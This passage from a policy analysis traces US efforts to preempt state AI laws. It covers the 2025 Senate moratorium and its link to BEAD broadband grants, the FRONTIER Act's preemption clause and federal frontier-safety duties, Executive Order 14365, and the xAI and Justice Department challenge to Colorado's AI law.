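Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. Her *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* used the example of Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD funds and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah could not pass any of those funds on to internet providers until it certified that it complied with the pause, even if it wanted none of the new money. The agency that runs BEAD could also take the $317 million back and offer it again with the AI condition attached.

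In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) agreed that an earlier draft put all $42.45 billion at risk. They thought private parties could probably sue to stop a state from violating the moratorium, as airlines can under the Airline Deregulation Act. If so, a state that took the money could not have counted on the Commerce Department to overlook violations.

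Under the revised text, the clawback applied to a state only "if obligated any funds" from the new appropriation. In a follow-up, LawAI's *The AI moratorium* concluded that a state could now protect its existing grant by refusing the new money, but that a state that accepted any of it and then enforced an AI law, even unintentionally, could still lose its entire BEAD grant. This seems the better reading, because the same clause let the agency take back funds for wasteful or fraudulent spending, and that power plainly covered old grants as well as new ones.

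Cruz was right that states could opt out, but much more than $500 million was at stake for those that opted in, as his critics said. If the department had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have gained less than $4 million by accepting and put $317 million at risk. LawAI expected wealthy states that wanted to regulate AI, such as California and New York, to decline. The pause might then have applied mostly to poorer, rural states and left those two states' later frontier laws unaffected.

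### The compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium, partly because her state had its own protections for musicians and other performers. In late June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2025). The compromise cut the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing certain kinds of law, including laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. These laws had to apply generally and place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

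The compromise would have blocked a law like California's SB 53 in a state that had accepted the money, because such a law imposes documentation duties specifically on AI developers. A suit like California's 2026 case against OpenAI would have had a better chance of surviving, since it relies on consumer protection and nuisance law. OpenAI could still have argued that the suit imposed an undue burden.

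The compromise did not satisfy the moratorium's opponents. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, referring to the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Her complaint had some force because a company facing an ordinary consumer protection claim could have invoked the qualification about burdens.

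Blackburn abandoned the deal within hours of the vote. She told the Senate there were "problems with the language" and that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on online privacy and digital replicas while the states had acted. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader. He then withdrew the amendment. He said many colleagues would "prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested striking the whole provision by voice vote, which would have left no record of each senator's position.

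Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. The Senate struck the provision 99 to 1. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The Congressional Record lists the vote under 30 June because the session ran overnight, but the action record in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) dates it to 1 July.

The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the provision, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, other Republicans had little reason to defend an unpopular text that was likely to lose. The tally does not show how many of the 52 Republicans who voted to strike the provision objected to preemption itself. Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily suggests that many did not, though he had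 an obvious interest in saying so.

Blackburn argued that Congress should legislate first. "Until we pass something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium," she had said, according to PYMNTS. In December 2025 she proposed her own federal AI bill, which the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as creating "one rulebook". Cantwell also said after the vote that she wanted a new federal framework. The vote, which Hung describes as a clear rejection, was therefore more a rejection of a moratorium without a federal rule than of preemption in general.

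### The case for one national rule, and the case against

Supporters of the moratorium argued that 50 different sets of state rules would be costly to follow and would slow investment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made this argument in 2025, and it is still the industry's main argument. Broadband Breakfast reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group.

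In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI. More than 90% of the estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and CCIA made its own assumptions about both. If state laws delayed adoption only half as much as Wagener assumes, the extra revenue would fall by roughly half. The estimate also doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance.

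Butler (2025), whose privacy group campaigns against preemption, replied in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing state laws. He added that they could defend their interests in state legislatures, having put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees. The fear of 50 rulebooks has not come true so far for frontier developers, since the three state laws have nearly the same text. The argument for preemption is stronger for companies that use AI in hiring or insurance, where state rules differ more and the businesses affected are often smaller.

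The other main argument was competition with China. According to TechSpot, supporters said that American companies could not risk being held back by regulation while Chinese rivals had state backing. How much this matters depends on what a law requires. Publishing a safety framework takes a frontier developer little time compared with training a model, but a state limit on risk could delay a release. Opponents denied that the country had to choose between leadership and regulation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said that a federal framework could speed up American leadership in AI.

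The strongest objection to the moratorium was that it would have blocked state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, told followers that Congress was "incapable of meaningful AI regulation to protect the public" but capable of stopping the states from acting, according to Fortune (2025). Parents whose children had died after online harm also asked senators to remove the provision. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, said it would let AI companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability", PBS reported.

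Cruz answered that states would keep their general laws, including consumer protection law. That is a fair reply to the claim that companies would face no rules at all, but it is weaker for catastrophic risk, because general laws mostly apply after harm has occurred and rarely require a developer to report a danger beforehand. Supporters could also argue that a pause would give Congress time to write a national law, but it might equally have removed the pressure to write one, since the companies most affected would already have had relief from state rules.

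State officials of both parties objected to losing their authority. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. According to Axios, Republican senators worried about what the ban would do to valuable AI laws in their own states and to the BEAD broadband grants. Tying the ban to those grants had helped it get past the Byrd rule but also gave senators from rural states a reason to oppose it.

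Supporters can reply that this authority should not extend to a model sold nationwide. That argument is strongest against state laws that force a developer to change the model itself, and weaker against laws on disclosure or how local employers use AI.

### The attempt through the defense bill

Cruz said in September 2025 that the moratorium was "not at all dead". In November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he planned to put a version of it in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, and Trump endorsed the idea. Congress passes a defense authorization act nearly every year, so an unpopular provision attached to one has a good chance of becoming law.

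The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, so Scalise did not need to disguise a ban on state laws as a condition on grants. But the bill normally needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, which meant winning over Democrats. Butler reports that the plan lacked support from the leaders of both parties who were drafting the bill and from the Senate more broadly, and that prominent Republican governors opposed it again. The attempt had failed by December, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead.

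## The 2026 bills in Congress: freeze, ceiling or floor

In 2026, supporters of preemption began to pair it with federal requirements, which the 2025 moratorium had lacked. By November, the Democratic co-author of the leading House bill was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

The White House issued a legislative framework on 20 March. It asked Congress for what Broadband Breakfast quotes as a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for preemption of state AI laws that impose undue burdens. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes the framework as directing Congress to act, or to refrain from acting, on seven priorities. The framework does not itself preempt any state law. A court could not tell from the phrase "undue burdens" whether California's SB 53 survived, so Congress would have to define the term more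 precisely.

Senator Blackburn's plan for one federal rulebook became the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to the law firm Manatt, she had not formally introduced it, and it was unlikely to advance in its current form. Manatt expected parts of it, including those on liability, model evaluation and the safety of young people, to return in narrower bills. The detailed debate over preemption moved to the House.

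### The June draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them. The draft would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* described this as narrower than the 2025 moratorium. A state law on how employers use AI in hiring, for example, would seem to fall outside a freeze on regulating development. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the clause could preempt all three state frontier laws.

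In return, frontier developers would have had to prepare risk plans before releasing covered models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists further requirements for transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check a developer's safety work. The draft would also have written into statute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI models. Its director would have overseen evaluations of American and competitors' systems.

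The draft combined a moratorium's time limit with a federal standard. That answered the main objection of 2025 but did not persuade the people who had raised it. DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reports opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor.

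On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress against the freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The legislators predicted that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Massachusetts State Senator Michael Moore feared for his state's consumer protections, including data privacy laws. Privacy laws are hard to separate from laws on AI development, because a law that limits which personal data a company may use to train a model is both.

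Trahan had already signaled that she would accept changes. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) quotes her as saying on 9 June that "something needs to happen this year."

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July, with the same four cosponsors. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, replaces the freeze on regulating development with a narrower ban that has no end date. Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting.

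The bill's savings clause preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on a state's own use of AI. It would probably protect cases like California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on general laws. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three preempted areas, so the California and Illinois provisions on it should also survive. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

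Most of the federal duties resemble the state ones. A large frontier developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Federal law would define "large" as more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, whereas the state definitions use only yearly revenue.

In some respects the bill is stricter than the state laws. Those laws require developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the bill drops that condition. A developer whose model escaped from a test environment would have to file a federal report within 72 hours, even if the model had not hurt or deceived anyone. Penalties would run up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so failing to report for a month could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.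 The federal penalties would also apply to smaller frontier developers, unlike the states' main penalties.

The states would lose much of their power to write the rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue to enforce the federal duties. A suit by the US Attorney General would take priority over a state's.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November outline |
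| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws displaced | Laws regulating AI development | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | Laws weaker than the federal bill |
| State laws saved | Those that do not regulate development | General laws; rules for users and deployers; protection of minors; state procurement | More protective laws |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | No end date reported |
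| Published safety documents | Risk plans before release | Frameworks and transparency reports | Extra disclosure where AI helps build new models |
| Incident reports | Required | Within 72 hours | Expanded |
| Outside checks | Independent verification organizations | Yearly audits; further assessments for the biggest developers | Extra audits where AI helps build new models |
| Role of CAISI | Established in statute | None; a new Under Secretary of Commerce receives the reports | None reported |

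Supporters saw the July bill as a real improvement. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, calling the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praising its narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, agreed that the sponsors had fixed some problems but objected that preemption would start at once, while the market for outside assessors would take years to build.

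The bill's deadlines support that objection. If Congress enacted it on 1 March 2027, the bar on state laws would apply that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would not have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until 1 March 2028. The more demanding assessments of the biggest developers would begin even later. If Section 9(b) displaced existing state laws, the state framework duties could end a year before the federal ones began. Delaying preemption until each federal duty took effect would solve this.

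ARI also worried that the clause could reach beyond catastrophic risk, and the bill's wording supports that concern. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, but the preemption applies to anyone who builds an AI model. The incident-reporting area includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the danger is catastrophic. If a state required the maker of a small medical chatbot to report cases of harmful advice, it could argue that the Act preempted that requirement, even though the maker had no federal duty to report them.

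The gap could also grow over time. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold by regulation but may not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the federal duties, and the states could not extend their own reporting rules to cover them. Buzbee objects to ceilings because nobody else can correct the single regulator's mistakes, and that objection is especially strong here.

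### Three state laws under Section 9(b)

Much depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. Three examples are SB 53, the yearly audit in Illinois, and a hypothetical state law of June 2027 that requires incident reports within 24 hours. The hypothetical law also bars the release of any model that creates an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, as New York's original bill would have done. These examples again assume that Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027.

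If "new" means "adopted after the Act", SB 53 stands, but the 24-hour reporting rule is preempted. The Illinois audit requirement probably stands too, since the governor signed the law in 2026, though a developer could argue that a duty beginning in 2028 is new.

If "new" means "additional to the federal duties", the same state requirement could be preempted for one company but not another. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year but has spent only $700 million on AI development in three years. It would owe an audit as a large developer under Illinois law but not under the FRONTIER Act, so the Illinois audit would be additional and would be preempted. For a developer that owes both audits, the state audit might survive because it nearly duplicates the federal one. SB 53's separate report to a California office would seem to be additional for every developer.

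A court could also read "new" broadly enough to cover any duty that a state frontier law creates, whenever the state passed it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports this reading, since it describes the clause as "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois laws. The ban on "enforcing" state laws also supports it, since the ban would cover much less if every existing law were exempt. But the drafters could have left out "new" if they meant to displace every state frontier law, and courts generally try to give each word some effect. A sponsor's summary is also not part of the law that Congress votes on. The sponsors evidently meant to displace the three laws, but a state defending its statute would have a reasonable argument.

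The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models may fall outside the three preempted areas, because it does not regulate disclosure, audits or incident reports. Read literally, Section 9(b) would stop a state from requiring a report about a dangerous model but leave it free to ban the model. The state could not, however, make release depend on an outside body's approval, which the clause expressly covers. A developer could still argue that a ban obstructs the federal scheme, in which the Commerce Secretary decides when a model is dangerous enough to stop. As in *Geier*, a narrow express preemption clause would not rule out broader implied conflict preemption.

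The version Trahan outlined on 19 November would use floor preemption instead. Broadband Breakfast reports that states could keep laws that are "more protective" than the bill. Trahan had not released the text by the end of November.

Under this version the imaginary law would be much more likely to survive. Its 24-hour deadline is stricter than the federal 72 hours, and the FRONTIER Act has no general ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. SB 53 is harder to classify. Its 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal one, and it requires no audit, but it covers some companies that the federal definition of a large developer leaves out. A court would have to weigh these differences against each other if it compared the statutes as wholes, but if it went duty by duty, it might find California's incident reporting rule preempted and keep the state's framework requirement for companies that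 have no such federal duty. The Illinois audit is so similar to the federal audit that it may be neither weaker nor more protective.

| State rule | Section 9(b) as introduced | Floor version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's 15-day incident report | Stands if "new" means adopted after the Act; otherwise probably falls | Probably falls if courts compare duty by duty |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Depends on the meaning of "new", and perhaps on the company | Unclear, because the two audits are nearly equal |
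| 24-hour incident report, adopted in 2027 | Falls | Probably stands |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases, adopted in 2027 | May stand, because it is outside the three areas | Probably stands |

Utah may soon become a real case, because Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of HB 286, plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, Keith reports. The savings clause for minors would probably protect the bill's requirements for child safety plans. Section 9(b) as introduced would bar its requirements for general safety plans and incident reports if Utah adopted them after the federal bill became law. Under a floor, Utah's 15-day reporting deadline would again be weaker than the federal one, while HB 286's right for whistleblowers to sue has no federal counterpart.

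The FRONTIER Act as introduced gives no agency the power to decide which state laws it displaces, so courts would decide when a developer sued to block a state law or raised preemption as a defense against a state's lawsuit. Different courts could reach different answers, and a cautious developer would probably comply with both the federal and state rules in the meantime. Trahan could instead let an agency judge what is "more protective". That would be faster, but it would give an administration hostile to state AI laws a way to weaken the floor without amending the law.

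### Whether Washington could enforce a limit on risk

The FRONTIER Act goes further than the state laws toward a risk ceiling, mainly through its emergency powers. Its disclosure rules let developers choose their own risk thresholds, as the state laws do. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and an ambitious Under Secretary might try to use them to prescribe thresholds. But Trahan's office describes this rulemaking power as "narrow", so a developer would have good grounds to challenge such a rule.

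The biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face assessments at least every six months by a licensed independent verification organization. The organization would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

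This definition sets a standard for acceptable risk but no fixed ceiling, because the permitted risk rises with the expected benefit. If two models had the same chance of causing a catastrophe, but the developer expected one to be worth ten times as much to medicine, that model could pass while the other failed. The definition also does not specify whose benefits and risks count. A foreign government might reasonably worry that an assessor would accept a danger to its citizens in exchange for benefits to Americans.

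The bill sets penalties for refusing to hire an assessor, denying it access or not filing the required reports, but it does not clearly penalize a company for failing this test. Within 14 days of a bad assessment, the company would have to describe how it had responded or intended to respond to the recommended corrections. It is much less clear whether the company would have to make those corrections, although later regulations could require them in some circumstances.

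The emergency power is much stronger. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

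The scope of the power depends on another loose definition. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a "foreseeable and material risk" of severe harm. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary stop a model that posed such a risk today, even if nobody expected an accident soon, which would come close to a general power to limit risk. A court might well require more urgency, since otherwise the word "imminent" would add very little.

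Suppose the President agreed with other governments that no frontier model may carry more than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing a thousand people. That limit would not itself bind developers. If a developer exceeded it, the Secretary could issue an emergency order only by finding that its model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would not have to act even then, because the bill provides only that the Secretary "may" issue an order.

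The bill also makes this procedure the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from improvised orders, and it would at least give other governments one procedure to watch. But if a court found that a model over the agreed limit was not imminently dangerous, the President would need another legal basis for stopping it. To enforce the limit reliably, Congress would have to write it into a statute or authorize an agency to set it. None of the reported changes in Trahan's November outline would do either.

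### Who supports which version

The sponsors presented their July bill as a replacement for a patchwork of state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards. Trahan's revision is less uniform, and Obernolte had not signed on to it by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may advance it without him.

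Industry wants uniformity most, but its support for the bill was never complete. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Computer & Communications Industry Association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July version. The association's president, Matt Schruers, argued at the 1 December panel that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. His argument supports a broad preemption law better than it supports this bill, whose federal duties apply only to companies that train frontier models.

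State officials opposed the June freeze but are less united on catastrophic risk. On 22 November, the National Governors Association said the federal government should handle national and international AI risks. Keith reports that Fiefia, who had signed the legislators' letter in June, took a similar position at the December panel. Fiefia wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His own frontier bill presumably fills a gap until Congress acts.

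These positions leave room for a compromise in which a federal law governs frontier models and the states keep authority over nearly everything else. They are also consistent with states keeping their own frontier laws until a federal law works. A governor can think that the federal government should handle international risks and still want SB 53 in force until it does.

### After the November elections

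The elections made a ceiling much less likely. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to introduce her revision as a new bill. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of her bipartisan deal. Her move toward a floor makes her bill a better candidate for that framework.

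House Democrats have not yet decided who will write the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills.

A floor bill would still need Republican votes, because Democrats will be four short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill in the Senate. President Trump could also veto it. He has asked for a law that removes the burdens states impose, and a floor would preserve the strictest ones. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans might prefer a floor to no federal law, but a floor would give little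 certainty to the industry they want to help.

Congress could also preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill, as Republican leaders tried to do in 2025. Lau and colleagues describe the fight over the fiscal 2027 bill as one about chip exports to China and mention no preemption proposal. Negotiators could still add one before the final vote. They would do so after an election in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choices, according to an NBC exit poll.

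States may well act before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. If some of these states pass frontier laws in 2027 with duties that differ from California's, the industry's complaint about a patchwork will become more accurate, and a federal floor will do less to address it.

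## How the executive branch has acted against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. A year later, it has not led to a court ruling against any state AI law. But Colorado has replaced the law the administration attacked most, and a frontier safety bill failed in Utah after the White House objected.

The White House order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a policy of "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". It assigns federal officials tasks, most with deadlines.

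| Task | Who must do it | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up a task force to sue states | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Secretary | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Bar states on the list from some BEAD money | Commerce Secretary | 11 March 2026 | Still missing in late September, with no sign of it since |
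| Explain when the Federal Trade Commission Act preempts state AI laws | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, not final |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list appears | Deadline not yet running |
| Recommend a preemption law to Congress | White House advisers | None | Framework issued on 20 March |

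### Why the order cannot displace state law by itself

An executive order is an instruction from the President to people who work for him, and it is not among the kinds of law that the Supremacy Clause puts above state law. It can bind anyone else only if the Constitution or a statute authorizes it. The leading case dates from 1952, when President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman that authority, and the government had to give up the mills.

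An executive order can displace state law if it carries out a power that Congress has delegated to the President by statute. Order 14365 cites no such statute, only the Constitution and federal law in general, and Congress has not given the President power to set rules for AI developers. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a note by the law firm ZwillGen, explained a week after the signing. A developer that California sued for breaking SB 53 could not use the order as a defense.

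The executive order's drafters seem to have understood that the President has no power to preempt state laws himself. Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", and its recommendation to Congress would be unnecessary if he had that power. The task force must challenge state laws that are "inconsistent with the policy" of minimal burden, but a judge will ask whether a law violates the Constitution or a federal statute, so a very burdensome law can still be valid.

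### The administration's reasons

The order argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, while American companies are in a race with foreign adversaries. State activity has kept growing since 2025. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) counts around 1,400 state AI bills in the first half of 2026, but notes that most such bills are narrow and more than 80% fail. A small company may still have to pay a lawyer to find out which bills passed.

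The order also objects that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders, which may be the administration's best argument against the frontier laws. Three state legislatures have in effect set disclosure rules for the whole country, and voters in states such as Texas and Ohio had no say in them. If a national rule is going to exist anyway, there is a good democratic case for national officials to write it. The start-up argument is weaker against these laws, since their heaviest duties fall only on large companies.

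The order also claims that some states push companies to make their models less truthful. It singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which it says might force models to give false results to equalize outcomes across protected groups.

The administration presents its actions as temporary. The order describes them as a check on "the most onerous and excessive laws" until Congress sets a national standard. It is not unusual for the Justice Department to sue a state over a law it considers unconstitutional, and the state can respond in court. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the task force would challenge state laws that are "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful", a more modest aim than the order's own wording.

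These are strong reasons for Congress to legislate, but weaker ones for the executive branch to act alone, because Congress had twice considered preempting state AI laws in 2025 and had not done so.

The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI limit only what White House advisers may recommend to Congress. The sections on lawsuits and funding have no such exceptions, so the order protects child safety laws less than ZwillGen suggests when it describes them as exempt from the federal effort.

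### Lawsuits and the Commerce Clause

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in a memo of 9 January 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). The executive order suggests two grounds for the task force's lawsuits and adds a catch-all for laws "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment" (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). LawAI interprets the catch-all as permission to use any legal basis the department can come up with.

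One suggested ground, preemption by existing federal regulations, does not help much against the frontier laws because there are no federal regulations on frontier safety for them to conflict with.

The other ground is the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and the Supreme Court infers from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. An AI company that sells the same model everywhere might argue that California is regulating the entire country when it regulates that model.

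The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very tight confinement. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns were elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law treated California farmers the same as those in other states, but asked the Court to strike it down because of its practical effect outside California. All nine justices declined to adopt a rule against state laws on that ground, because many ordinary state laws affect business elsewhere.

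The producers also asked the Court to weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. They lost five to four, but the majority did not agree on why. Some of its members thought judges could not sensibly compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objections to cruelty, and some thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. Six justices wanted to keep the balancing test for future cases, so the Justice Department could still use it.

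SB 53 would probably survive that test. It covers developers according to their computing power and revenue, wherever they are based, and several of the largest have their headquarters in California. Its burden is also lighter than the one on pork producers, who had to rebuild barns or give up a huge market, because a frontier developer mainly has to write documents and file reports. The department could reply that the burden will grow as more states pass laws, but that argument would be stronger against a state law that required changes to the model itself, especially if another state required the opposite change.

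California's reporting requirement for internal use may be easier to challenge. Suppose a Texas company offers one model to Californians and uses a more advanced one only inside its Texas offices. California may require a summary of the catastrophic risk from using the second model internally, although nobody in California has bought or used it. The pork law in *Ross* applied only to meat sold in the state. California would have to argue that an escaped model could harm its residents from anywhere, which is plausible but goes further than *Ross*.

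The order also suggests a First Amendment challenge, since Commerce's list must include laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to "disclose or report information." In 2024 the federal appeals court for California ruled against part of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 likewise compels it to publish opinions about which dangers are catastrophic. California could answer that the law lets developers choose their own thresholds and mostly requires facts about their safety practices. This answer seems stronger for test results than for a company's judgment of what is dangerous.

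No federal court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments in a case about a frontier AI law. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the preemption fight mentioned only lawsuits against Colorado.

### xAI v. Colorado

Colorado's SB24-205, passed in 2024, applied to AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a mortgage, a college place or a job interview. It did not address catastrophic risk. It required developers of these systems and businesses that used them to meet disclosure and reporting requirements and take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law was unpopular with industry from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start to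 30 June 2026.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026. Its main claim was that Colorado was violating the First Amendment by making developers change what their models express. The company also argued that the law was too vague, that it regulated business outside Colorado and that it denied equal protection.

Later that month the Justice Department asked to join the case, but only on equal protection grounds. In its 24 April announcement, the department objected that Colorado's law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, known as disparate impact, and that it exempted discrimination meant to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination" (Justice Department, 2026).

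Suppose a lender's model never sees an applicant's race but approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The law could give the model's developer a reason to narrow that gap. The department's theory is that the developer would then have to consider race when adjusting the model, so the state would be pressuring a private company to treat people differently by race. Colorado could reply that a developer can often narrow the gap without treating applicants differently by race, for instance by dropping a variable that predicts race better than it predicts repayment. Federal employment law has also restricted disparate impact for decades, and a ruling for the department might put that law in doubt. The objection to the diversity exemption looks stronger, because the exemption openly favored some kinds of discrimination over others.

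The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join private lawsuits over unequal treatment by race or sex, which may explain why the Justice Department limited itself to an equal protection claim. Its officials made broader arguments in public. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate called laws like Colorado's a threat to "national and economic security", which the department did not have to prove to win on equal protection.

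Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued and before any court had ruled, and the original law never took effect. Broadband Breakfast describes the new law as based on notice and quotes EPIC's criticism that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

The governor and many legislators had wanted to change the law well before Trump signed his order, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. But the suits and the June start date made it riskier to delay the law again or leave it unchanged. The administration got much of what it wanted without having to defend its legal theory before a judge.

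A ruling for the department would have done little against the frontier laws anyway. SB 53 does not require developers to compare outcomes by race or sex, and it has no diversity exemption. xAI's free speech and Commerce Clause claims could have mattered more for SB 53, but the challenged law was replaced before a judge had to rule on them.

### The list of onerous laws

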